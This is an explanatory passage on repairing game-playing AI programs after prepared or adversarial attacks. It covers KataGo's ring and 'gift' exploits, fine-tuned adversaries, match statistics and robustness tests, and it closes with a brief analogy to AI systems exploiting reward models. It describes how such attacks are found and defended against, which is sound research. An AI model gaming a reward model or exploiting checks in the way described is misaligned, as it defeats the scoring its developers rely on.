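Changing the opening book takes minutes and stops an opponent from repeating a line, but the new line may lead to positions that the program plays worse. The repair fails if the opponent can reach the same kind of position through another opening. In Bahrain, the Fritz team changed the openings, but the program played its endgames no better. A developer can test whether the weakness remains by switching the book off and starting the program from a dozen positions similar to the one it lost.

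Choosing randomly among good replies makes a prepared win less reliable. Suppose a program has three equally good replies to an opening, and the opponent has a prepared win against one of them. If the program chooses at random, the win works in a third of the games. But if the opening comes up in every game of a six-game match, the chance that the win works at least once is 1 − (2/3)^6, or 91%. A developer who knows which reply loses should remove it. Randomness is more useful against prepared lines that the developer doesn't know about. It weakens play whenever the program picks a move worse than its first choice, and it doesn't help if the program makes the same mistake after all three replies.

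### Patching the code

A patch is the right repair for a bug like the one in Selene, which couldn't process an unpromoted bishop. The developer corrects the rule and then tests every kind of legal move, including moves no sensible player would make.

Patching a blind spot is riskier, because a fixed rule also applies in positions that the developer never considered. The patch that kept KataGo from passing too early stopped the first attack completely. FAR AI notes that it also meant games usually continued to the end. It did not change how KataGo judged rings of stones, which the next adversary exploited.

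A later adversary exploited a similar restriction by passing several times at the start of its games. When the adversary was Black, KataGo could have won at once by passing too, because White wins an empty board on the bonus points. But one of KataGo's settings stopped it from passing, so it played on and later lost a ring. Switching the setting off defeats this adversary when it plays Black. Tom Tseng and colleagues, who trained the adversary for *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, thought training with the setting off would probably have produced another ring attack.

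### Searching longer

More search requires no new training and usually makes the program stronger in ordinary games as well. But it takes more time or hardware, since eight times as many visits per move take about eight times as long on the same machine.

How much extra search helps depends on the attack. The passing adversary won 91% of its games against a retrained KataGo at 512 visits per move, but only 5% at 4,096. Another adversary won 59% against the same network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against a victim with more than 512. A developer therefore can't assume that an attack will fail just because the match version searches far more than the copy the attacker trained against.

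To judge whether extra search is correcting the mistake, the developer needs a baseline. Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly a program's results improve against a copy of itself when only the program gets more search. Against the strongest adversaries, the programs under attack needed more extra search to start winning than that rate would predict. This suggests that the extra search examined many more positions without reaching the ones that mattered.

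### AlphaGo from Lee Sedol to Ke Jie

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is an early example of a program whose developers knew about a weakness but had little time to repair it. By the usual account, the European champion Fan Hui lost to AlphaGo 5–0 in October 2015 and then helped the team test it. He found a serious weakness in his practice games, and the developers knew before their March 2016 match with Lee Sedol that the program could badly misjudge some positions.

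AlphaGo won the first three games. On move 78 of the fourth, counting both players' moves, Lee placed a stone between two black stones in the centre. AlphaGo's network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, so the search had explored the move little. AlphaGo replied badly, and its estimate of its winning chances stayed near 70% until about move 87. By then the game was lost, although later analysis suggested that a correct reply to move 78 would have kept AlphaGo ahead. Lee had been looking for a way to complicate the game, so his win is not evidence that he knew of the weakness beforehand.

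AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-rated player, 3–0 in May 2017. DeepMind said it had trained this version's networks on AlphaGo's own games and search results, relying much less on human games. It also said the program ran on a single machine and used about a tenth as much computation as the 2016 version. These were general improvements, and DeepMind published little about how it had dealt with particular mistakes.

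AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie, the best human player, is good evidence of its strength in ordinary play. It is much weaker evidence that DeepMind had removed the kind of misjudgement that Lee exposed, because Ke Jie had only three games to find one. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo without releasing it, so outsiders could not train an adversary against it as they later did against KataGo.

### Training KataGo on losing positions

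A more direct method is to train the program on the positions it loses. David Wu, KataGo's creator, began doing this with rings of stones in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's attack. As online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, he added more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

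To repair a known weakness through training, the developer needs only a set of positions, but the network may have to play many games from them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes training KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors to understand a single Go problem that modern programs all failed. Training on too narrow a set can also damage the program's play in other positions. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a network trained for a few months only on nine-by-nine boards became one of the strongest at that size, but "will have forgotten how to evaluate other sizes accurately". Wu avoided this by keeping more than 99% of KataGo's training games ordinary.

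The training worked against the original adversary, but that adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. The retrained KataGo then stopped losing to it. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against KataGo's network from May 2023, which means they continued training the existing adversary instead of starting again. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

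Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which they estimate is already stronger than any human at 64 visits per move. A fine-tuned ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. FAR AI has published sample games in which the adversary first builds a sizable group in the centre and KataGo then forms its ring around it.

A second adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives it two stones and then needs to capture one back. The recapture is illegal because it would recreate an earlier board position, which Go forbids, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives the moves forbidden by this rule as part of its input, so it had the information to avoid the trap. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

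Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so training on rings probably did not create the weakness.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, so its true win rate was below about 2% with 95% confidence. A developer who saw only these results would reasonably have concluded that the repair had worked.

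Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another adversary against the May 2024 network. This adversary led KataGo into larger, longer rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took only 293 V100 days, which six of those processors could complete in the eight weeks that Kramnik had with Deep Fritz. It required a trained adversary to start from, which the researchers had already built.

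### Why the old attack's failure proved little

When a program trains against a fixed attack, its training covers only the positions that attack produces. Any change to the network that handles those positions will stop the losses, even if the network still can't reliably evaluate rings of stones in general. Testing the program against the same attack can't show whether the repair is general, but a new adversary can expose a narrow repair by searching for positions that the training missed.

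To a person, the different rings are all the same problem, solved by capturing the stones inside first. Tseng and colleagues expect that an amateur who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly beat them all. KataGo's networks learned to defend against particular rings, but that defense didn't transfer to rings with differently shaped groups inside.

One explanation, from a comment under the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, is that the network doesn't learn the general rule because large rings hardly ever occur in its games, and judging them correctly would need a more complicated method that takes up more of its capacity. Small rings, such as those around a single eye, are common and easy to recognise, so the network learns those.

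If rarity were the whole explanation, many more ring games should solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues tried that in their second experiment.

### Training against fresh adversaries

A developer can train an adversary, train the program to beat it, and then train another adversary against the improved program, instead of collecting positions by hand. This takes far more computation than adding positions, but the developer doesn't have to know what the weakness is.

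DeepMind built the search for weaknesses into AlphaStar's training. In the final system of 2019, three main agents, one for each StarCraft II race, trained alongside nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents. Once such an exploiter won reliably, or had trained long enough without doing so, DeepMind stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to a network trained on human games, so that it could find a new weakness. The other six exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole population of stored agents.

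The main agents played themselves and the stored copies, and met the opponents that gave them trouble more often. One way to do this is to give each opponent a weight of

(1 − w)²,

where w is the main agent's win rate against it. Suppose the agent wins 90% of its games against one exploiter, 70% against another and 40% against a third. The weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so it would play 2%, 20% and 78% of these games against them. Keeping the old exploiters in the pool matters because a program can learn to beat a new attack and forget how to answer an earlier one.

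Training used three main agents and nine exploiters, so most of the agents existed to find weaknesses. But an exploiter finds only the weaknesses exposed by the strategies its training leads it to try. MaNa found a weakness in his live win in January 2019, even though DeepMind was already using exploiters by then.

For their own version, Tseng and colleagues started from the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary against the new program and began the next round. The games against itself were meant to preserve the program's strength, since larger shares of adversary games had often weakened it in preliminary trials.

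In each round, the program was soon winning over 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits, and it also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries played poor Go and kept using much the same trick.

No version of the program trained against the ninth adversary, so it served as a test. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used a ring with a small diamond of stones inside, while earlier adversaries had used very large inner groups or groups with unresolved captures. The program had played nearly a fifth of its training games against ring attacks, far more than the official KataGo, and it still lost to new ones, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the weakness. The examples were probably also too similar to one another.

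To test the final program against an opponent that hadn't seen the intermediate versions, the researchers took an early adversary that didn't use rings and trained it against the final program alone. It too learned to use rings, but in an unusual way. It led the program to build bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. An opponent normally can't separate the pairs, because if he plays in one half of the gap, the owner plays in the other. The adversary surrounded a ring containing these joints and threatened to cut one. By connecting the joint, the program filled the ring's last safe liberty, which let the adversary capture everything on the next move.

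This attack won 81% of games at 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, FAR AI's page on the experiment, reports a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 visits. More search protects the program against this attack, but the ninth adversary's results show that the program is not safe at high visits.

The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the repaired one. Tseng and colleagues estimate the drop in strength at 107 Elo points, which still leaves the program far stronger than any human.

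The nine rounds took 282 V100 days of training for the program and 5,114 for the adversaries, about 18 times as much. Nearly all the compute went to finding new attacks rather than learning to beat known ones. A developer would therefore benefit more from ways to find attacks with less compute than from longer training against the same attacks.

### Changing the network design

If every repair to a network leaves the same kind of mistake, the cause may be the network's design. KataGo and most other strong Go programs have used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Judging a large ring requires information to travel all the way round, which takes many layers. A vision transformer might judge rings better because distant parts of the board can influence each other within one layer.

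For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a 16-layer vision transformer for 563 V100 GPU-days. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation. At 65,536 visits it was still roughly as strong as the best professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals the researchers hired.

An adversary fine-tuned against the transformer network won 78% of games at that setting. FAR AI points out that several other strong Go programs share the ring weakness, which had made their common network type a plausible cause. The researchers also trained a convolutional network in the same way for comparison, and the adversary beat that one too, so the weakness it exploited wasn't specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and the weakness showed no sign of going away.

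The researchers think learning by self-play is a more likely cause of the weakness than a lack of depth, although a deeper transformer might do better. This one lost to the attack even on a 13-by-13 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel, and it misjudged a ring that they set up by hand on an 11-by-11 board. A program that plays only copies of itself seldom faces an opponent who deliberately builds positions that both copies misjudge.

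The table collects the attacks on all three defences. The attackers' totals include the training of the earlier adversaries from which they started.

| Defended program | Its training, V100 days | New attack | Attacker's training, V100 days | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | Ring | 3,378 (13%) | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Ring | 4,476 (13%) | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
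| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 (6%) | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Larger ring | 3,671 (9%) | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Ninth adversary | 7,337 (26%) | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Bamboo joints | 1,401 (5%) | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Opening passes, then a ring | 2,434 (9%) | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
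| Vision transformer | 563 | Ring | 2,632 (467%) | 78% at 65,536 |

The last percentage is very different because the transformer program had so little training. Fine-tuning the existing adversary against it took 409 V100 days, or 73% of the compute used to train the program. Even so, the attack shows that changing the network type didn't remove the weakness.

### How much the repairs helped

None of the three defences stopped a newly trained adversary, but *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, concludes that finding new attacks took more computation than against an undefended KataGo. The win rates at high visits support this. The original adversary won 72% of games even at 10 million visits, while no attack on the retrained KataGo networks won more than 56% at 65,536. The advantage is less clear at low visits. At 256 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary was winning over 60% of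 games after 500 V100 days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the original network.

The opponent's abilities matter too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original attack, reproduced several of the new ones by hand. FAR AI notes that the gift attack is hard for people to learn and requires more precision as the program searches more. In its example of Pelrine winning with the gift attack, KataGo was limited to one visit per move. So a developer preparing for a match against a person could reasonably repair a ring weakness before a gift weakness, even though the gift adversary had the higher win rate at 512 visits.

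### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments, mostly in ways that make it stronger or faster. Its network design had already changed once during the period they cover. In January 2023, KataGo's training site announced a network about as strong as the largest existing ones but faster to run. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks in the table are of this newer type, so the redesign did not fix the ring problem.

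*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* combines the two kinds of network in a design called ResTNet, which alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. The design raised the program's win rate on full-size boards from 53.6% to 60.9% and, according to the abstract, also deals with ring patterns. Tseng and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of this work, call the design more robust but still vulnerable on a set of positions from the original attack. Better results on such positions are encouraging, but they only measure how the program handles an old attack.

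KataGo's release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, announce experimental support for training transformers, which the playing program couldn't yet use. The notes list many bug fixes but don't mention ring positions. By late August, KataGo had reached version 1.18.1. The project also released transformer networks for play that year. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in its notice *Transformers are here* significantly stronger analysis at the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights".

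A developer can't infer from stronger play and fewer misreads how these networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them. The networks are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, and Wu's training on ring positions may have continued to help. But KataGo's earlier networks also became stronger while remaining vulnerable to new ring attacks. Someone entering a match with a 2026 network should assume that it still has the weakness until a new adversary has failed to exploit it.

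### A repair test

A developer needs to test separately how a repaired program handles the old attack, new attacks and ordinary play. Suppose a Go program has lost repeatedly to a ring attack and the developer has retrained it. Before retraining, the developer saved the attacking program and kept some variations of the attack out of the training data, with different inner groups and in different parts of the board.

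After the repair, the developer trains a new adversary against the repaired program, with a budget that a serious opponent might have. The developer also trains an adversary against the old program with the same budget, to see whether the repair made the attack harder. All games use the match settings. These results are invented, and the intervals use the Wilson formula from the chess example.

| Test | Result | 95% interval |
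|---|---|---|
| Old attack against old program | Attacker wins 180 of 200 | 85–93% |
| Old attack against repaired program | Attacker wins 4 of 200 | 1–5% |
| Saved variations against repaired program | Attacker wins 30 of 200 | 11–21% |
| New adversary against old program | Attacker wins 150 of 200 | 69–80% |
| New adversary against repaired program | Attacker wins 124 of 200 | 55–68% |
| Repaired program against old program, ordinary games | Repaired program wins 480 of 1,000 | 45–51% |

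The repair has almost stopped the old attack. The saved variations still win 15% of the time, which suggests that the program has partly learned the particular positions it trained on. A new adversary wins 62% of the time, so someone who can train one against a practice copy still has a good chance in the match. The rate against the old program was higher, at 75%, but the difference may come from luck in training.

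The intervals don't account for that luck because they cover only chance variation between games. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly at 16 visits or more, which could have made the program look safe at those points. But the ninth adversary beat all the earlier versions of the program. The original ring adversary also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly learned an attack that worked against deep searches. The developer should train several adversaries from different starting points, and report the training budget along with any failure to find an attack.

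A win rate s in ordinary games without draws corresponds to an Elo difference of

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

For s = 0.48 this is about −14 points, and the interval runs from −36 to +8. The repair may have weakened the program slightly or not at all. The developer should also play both versions against unrelated programs, because two versions of the same program share many tendencies and may share the blind spot.

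Whether to use the repaired version depends on the opponent. Against a person who has practised the old attack and can't train an adversary, it is clearly better, since it gives up little strength and removes most of that person's prepared wins. Against a team that will get a practice copy and several weeks of computing time, the 62% matters most. In that case, the developer should spend the time left before the freeze finding more varied attacks to train on and checking whether a strong player can carry out the new attack by hand.

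## Judging what a prepared win shows

A player who beats a program after weeks of preparation has clearly found something that works. Showing that one version has a repeatable weakness takes different evidence from showing that the human is the stronger player or that the program's whole design is fragile, though people often draw such broader conclusions from a prepared win.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
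|---|---|
| The human is the stronger player | Many games against the match version, with wins of different kinds |
| This version has a repeatable weakness | A method that wins again under the match settings, much more often than the same player wins without it |
| The whole design is fragile | Attacks that also work on separately built programs, and new attacks that work after repairs |

If the usual account is right, Akutsu's bait showed a weakness in the 2015 version of AWAKE. It didn't show that Akutsu was the stronger player, or that other shogi programs would have taken the bait.

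To distinguish a weakness from a difference in strength, Wang and colleagues checked whether their adversary could beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. It did. A player who was simply better at Go than KataGo would also beat the amateurs, and the researchers would have hesitated to call such a player an attack. One gap in their evidence is that when Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary, its search was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of him would have changed much, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

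A human challenger can take a similar test by playing the same program without using the prepared method, or another program of about the same strength. If he wins those games too, he is probably just the better player.

It is harder to show that a whole design is fragile, because an attack may work against only one version. During training, the adversary that relied on an early pass kept beating the newest KataGo network, but its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. The ring attack is much better evidence of a fragile design, because people have used it against several separately developed programs. But the adversary that discovered it won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it had room to set up a ring.

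### What a score of 7–2 can settle

Sharp beat the three human defenders 7–2 in the 2015 Arimaa Challenge. If the nine games were independent and Sharp had the same chance in each, the Wilson formula from the chess example gives its true win rate as

(0.991 ± 0.345) / 1.427,

or about 45% to 94%. This interval includes 50%, so the score doesn't settle who was stronger. Between equal players, one named side would win at least seven of nine games about 9% of the time. A single extra win would have changed the verdict, since the interval for 8–1 starts at 57%. Smaller differences in strength take far longer to establish. A player who wins 60% of the games needs about 100 of them before the interval excludes 50%.

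Wu also reports that Sharp won 18 games in a row against other programs, but neither those games nor the screening games measure its strength against the three defenders.

The order of the results is another reason for caution. Sharp won the first six games and then lost two of the last three. This may be chance, since two losses placed at random among nine games would both fall in the last three about one time in twelve. But the defenders may also have learned from the first six games, or taken more risks once Sharp had won the Challenge. If they did either, there was no single win rate to estimate.

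Claims that programs are superhuman also depend on short matches. Wang and colleagues based their estimate of KataGo's strength partly on an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that ELF would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time. In a footnote, they concede that a 20–0 score supports a lower bound of only about 83% on ELF's win rate against players like those four, though this is still ample evidence that ELF was the stronger side.

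### Repeated wins with one line

Suppose a player beats a nearly deterministic program 7–2, and all seven wins follow the same prepared line. He lost the other two games, in which the program left the line early. His score is the same as Sharp's but is much weaker evidence of his strength. Once he had won with the line, he could expect to win with it again, so the six later wins mostly confirm that the program hadn't changed. If the developer removes the line, the best guide to the next match is his 0–2 score in the other games, which is compatible with any win rate up to about 66%.

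Statisticians can express this as an effective number of games. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two games, n games carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, nine games count as nine. With ρ = 0.5 they count as 1.8, and with ρ = 1 as a single game. Nobody usually knows ρ for a real match, so it is more practical to report the results separately for each line.

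Repeated play can also distort a program's rating. Wang and colleagues warn against relying too much on a KataGo program's rank on a public server, because people can play it many times and adjust while it stays the same. Its rank may then understate how well it would do against equally skilled people playing it for the first time.

One reproducible win is nevertheless enough to prove that a weakness exists, because the claim is only that some line beats this version. If the program is deterministic, the player can show this by replaying the game from the logged settings. If the program varies its moves, a single win may be luck, but a few more attempts are usually enough to tell. A player who normally wins one game in 100 would win at least two out of three by chance only about once in 3,400 sets of three games. As with the 30 chess baits, though, he has to count all his attempts.

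### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap because he thought humans can't beat such a program in an even game, and that three stones would give him the advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he spent months studying KataGo beforehand. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice games, even with two stones.

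Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the first game, KataGo's second move approached his corner stone from an unusual distance. Shin estimated that the move lost KataGo about a point but made a month of his preparation useless (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game, Shin steered KataGo into a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left fewer chances for another surprise. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he then abandoned his plan to avoid fighting, cut a large white group in two on move 102, and won by 4.5 points. KataGo opened differently again in the third game, but Shin concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points.

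The Wilson interval for a 2–1 score runs from about 21% to 94%, so the match doesn't show that Shin would usually win even with two stones. Shin himself said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently at that handicap. He had already conceded that KataGo is stronger without a handicap.

It is less clear whether he found a repeatable weakness. The long opening in the second game reduced KataGo's choices, which is good preparation against a program that varies its moves, but KataGo played it correctly. Shin said afterwards that the program's weakness seemed to be that it is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This could be a real pattern, because a search that assumes the best reply is unlikely to choose a trap that only a tired person would miss, and in handicap games the program starts behind. Checking this would require testing KataGo in many losing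 positions.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo program nine stones and beat it with the ring attack. Shin, by far the better player, received two stones from a different program and still lost once. The programs were several years apart, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how little a win that exploits a known weakness depends on overall strength.

### How to report a weakness

A report should state the exact version of the program, because even a small modification can matter. When Wang and colleagues restricted KataGo's passing, one of their experimental adversaries learned to set up a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses stones. In the example game, the normal version passed and won by 8.5 points, while the restricted version had to move and lost by 25.5. This adversary consistently beat the restricted version but lost to the normal one, so a report that named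 only "KataGo" would have misled readers.

The program's settings matter as much. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, searching 1,600 visits, had made the losing mistake against an early version of the ring adversary. With 50,000 visits, the same network preferred a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 it did so in eight.

A useful report also covers the attacker's access to the program, the amount of preparation, the number of attempts including failures, whether the method works under match conditions, and whether it still works after the program is repaired. The table gives these details for Pelrine's games on the KGS server and for the adversary he learned the attack from.

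| Item | Human case | Machine-found case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Kellin Pelrine | The ring adversary |
| Version | JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by an outsider | KataGo network b40c256-s11840935168, from 2022 |
| Settings | Ordinary server games, no handicap | 19-by-19 board, 4,096 visits per move for KataGo and 600 for the adversary |
| Access | The adversary's game records, but not JBXKata005's network | Unlimited queries to KataGo's network, but not its weights |
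| Preparation | Study of those records; number of practice games not given | About a million training games, 2,223 V100 days |
| Attempts | 15 games, 14 wins | 1,000 games, 97.3% wins |
| Match conditions | Worked in normal play without computer help | Needs a computer that can query KataGo's network during the game |
| After a repair | No result for JBXKata005; Pelrine later reproduced attacks on repaired KataGo networks | None of 50 games won against the May 2023 network at 32 visits; 47% of 400 at 4,096 visits after 1,155 more V100 days |

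The adversary's result is more precise, but Pelrine's is more relevant to a match between a person and a program, because the match rules would almost certainly forbid querying the program's network during play. The most serious gap in Pelrine's column is the number of practice games. Without it, another player can't tell whether learning the attack takes a weekend or several months.

### From superhuman results to robustness

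The researchers conclude that superhuman average results don't make a program robust, meaning reliable even against an opponent who is looking for its mistakes. Their argument has four premises:

1. KataGo gets better results in ordinary games than any human.
2. One opponent beats it in most games, starting from an empty board and making only legal moves.
3. This opponent wins because KataGo blunders in positions that an ordinary player would handle correctly.
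4. A robust program would not make such blunders.

The conclusion follows because one counterexample refutes a general rule. The adversary's win rate is the evidence for the second premise. The third premise distinguishes this result from an ordinary defeat by a stronger player, and it needs a definition of a blunder.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes a test for whether a program is "human-robust". In it, an all-knowing observer can ask a person with ordinary skill to take over from the program for a few moves. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, like those of beginners who waste moves capturing stones that are already dead and happen to stop an attack. KataGo clearly fails this test, since an amateur could save its rings of stones almost every time.

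People disagree about the word "superhuman" in the first premise. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects it because strong human players can beat the best programs. According to Scientific American, KataGo's creator David Wu calls such programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. Wu's description is better, because ignoring KataGo's strength in normal play, where Shin needed two stones to compete with it, would be as misleading as ignoring the ring attack.

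### Three objections

Large rings hardly ever arise in normal games, which explains why the weakness barely affected KataGo's rating. If a program loses every game in which a ring appears, and rings appear in one ordinary game out of 10,000, its win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who can create a ring in nine games out of ten will beat the same program at least 90% of the time. The rarity of rings is a good reason for an amateur to keep using KataGo to review ordinary games, but it doesn't protect the program in a match against such an opponent.

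Another objection is that the attackers could query a frozen copy as often as they liked, which few real opponents can do. This access explains how they found the weakness, but KataGo would have misjudged rings even if nobody had had it. Someone who has learned the method can also win without the access, as Pelrine did against JBXKata005. Wang and colleagues infer that an attacker could practise on a public program and then beat a private one. The objection is stronger for a secret program that doesn't resemble any public one, because the attacker would have only a few games in which to find a weakness.

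It is also stronger for a program that keeps changing. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests defences that update a program while its opponents are still trying to learn an attack. Such a program would no longer be a fixed opponent, and the KataGo results don't show how well these defences would work.

The best objection is that a repaired program takes more computation to beat. Tseng and colleagues measure this as the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a chosen share of games without searching more than the program does. Researchers can only put an upper limit on this amount, since someone may discover an attack that needs less. The amount also depends on access, because an attacker who has a complete copy of the program can use it to play and win half the games without training anything.

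The repairs did make KataGo harder to exploit. After its additional training, the ring adversary won only 7 of 40 games (17.5%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 32%) against the May 2023 network at 100,000 visits. Wang and colleagues think that much more training against attacks might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues are also hopeful, because defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect against all of them.

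For a match, a developer only has to make a successful attack require more resources than the opponent has. But we still can't infer from a program's average strength that it is robust. The program trained against adversaries for nine rounds became harder to beat with a new attack at high visit counts, but slightly weaker in ordinary play.

### What follows for other AI systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so they take their success as a sign that many other systems are vulnerable. They mention automated trading and self-driving cars as areas where a similar failure could be disastrous. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be easy to make robust, because they play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a perfect player would be both the strongest and impossible to exploit. If developers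 can't make a Go program robust, they write, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks. Adam Gleave, who co-led both projects, told Scientific American that he draws a similar conclusion about language models.

This inference depends on Go being an easy case, and the researchers' own evidence gives some reason to doubt that it is. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The weakness may come from self-play, and both teams suggest that other training methods could produce more robust programs. The Go results refute the assumption that a very capable system must be robust, but finding out how fragile a particular trading system or language model is requires attacking that system.

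The analogy is closest where something searches for a system's mistakes. Developers sometimes train an AI system using a reward model, a network that scores the system's behaviour. The system learns to do whatever scores well, including things the reward model scores too highly by mistake. This puts the reward model in much the same position as KataGo facing an adversary, even if nobody intends an attack. There is much less searching for mistakes when a system only handles ordinary requests from people who want it to work.

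A ranking from game contests between language models has the same limits as an Elo rating if nobody has studied the models beforehand. To test the models against prepared opponents, an organiser would have to freeze each model with its instructions and settings, give a rival team time to practise against it, and hold the match under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the team would need to look for kinds of position that a model misjudges rather than exact sequences of moves.
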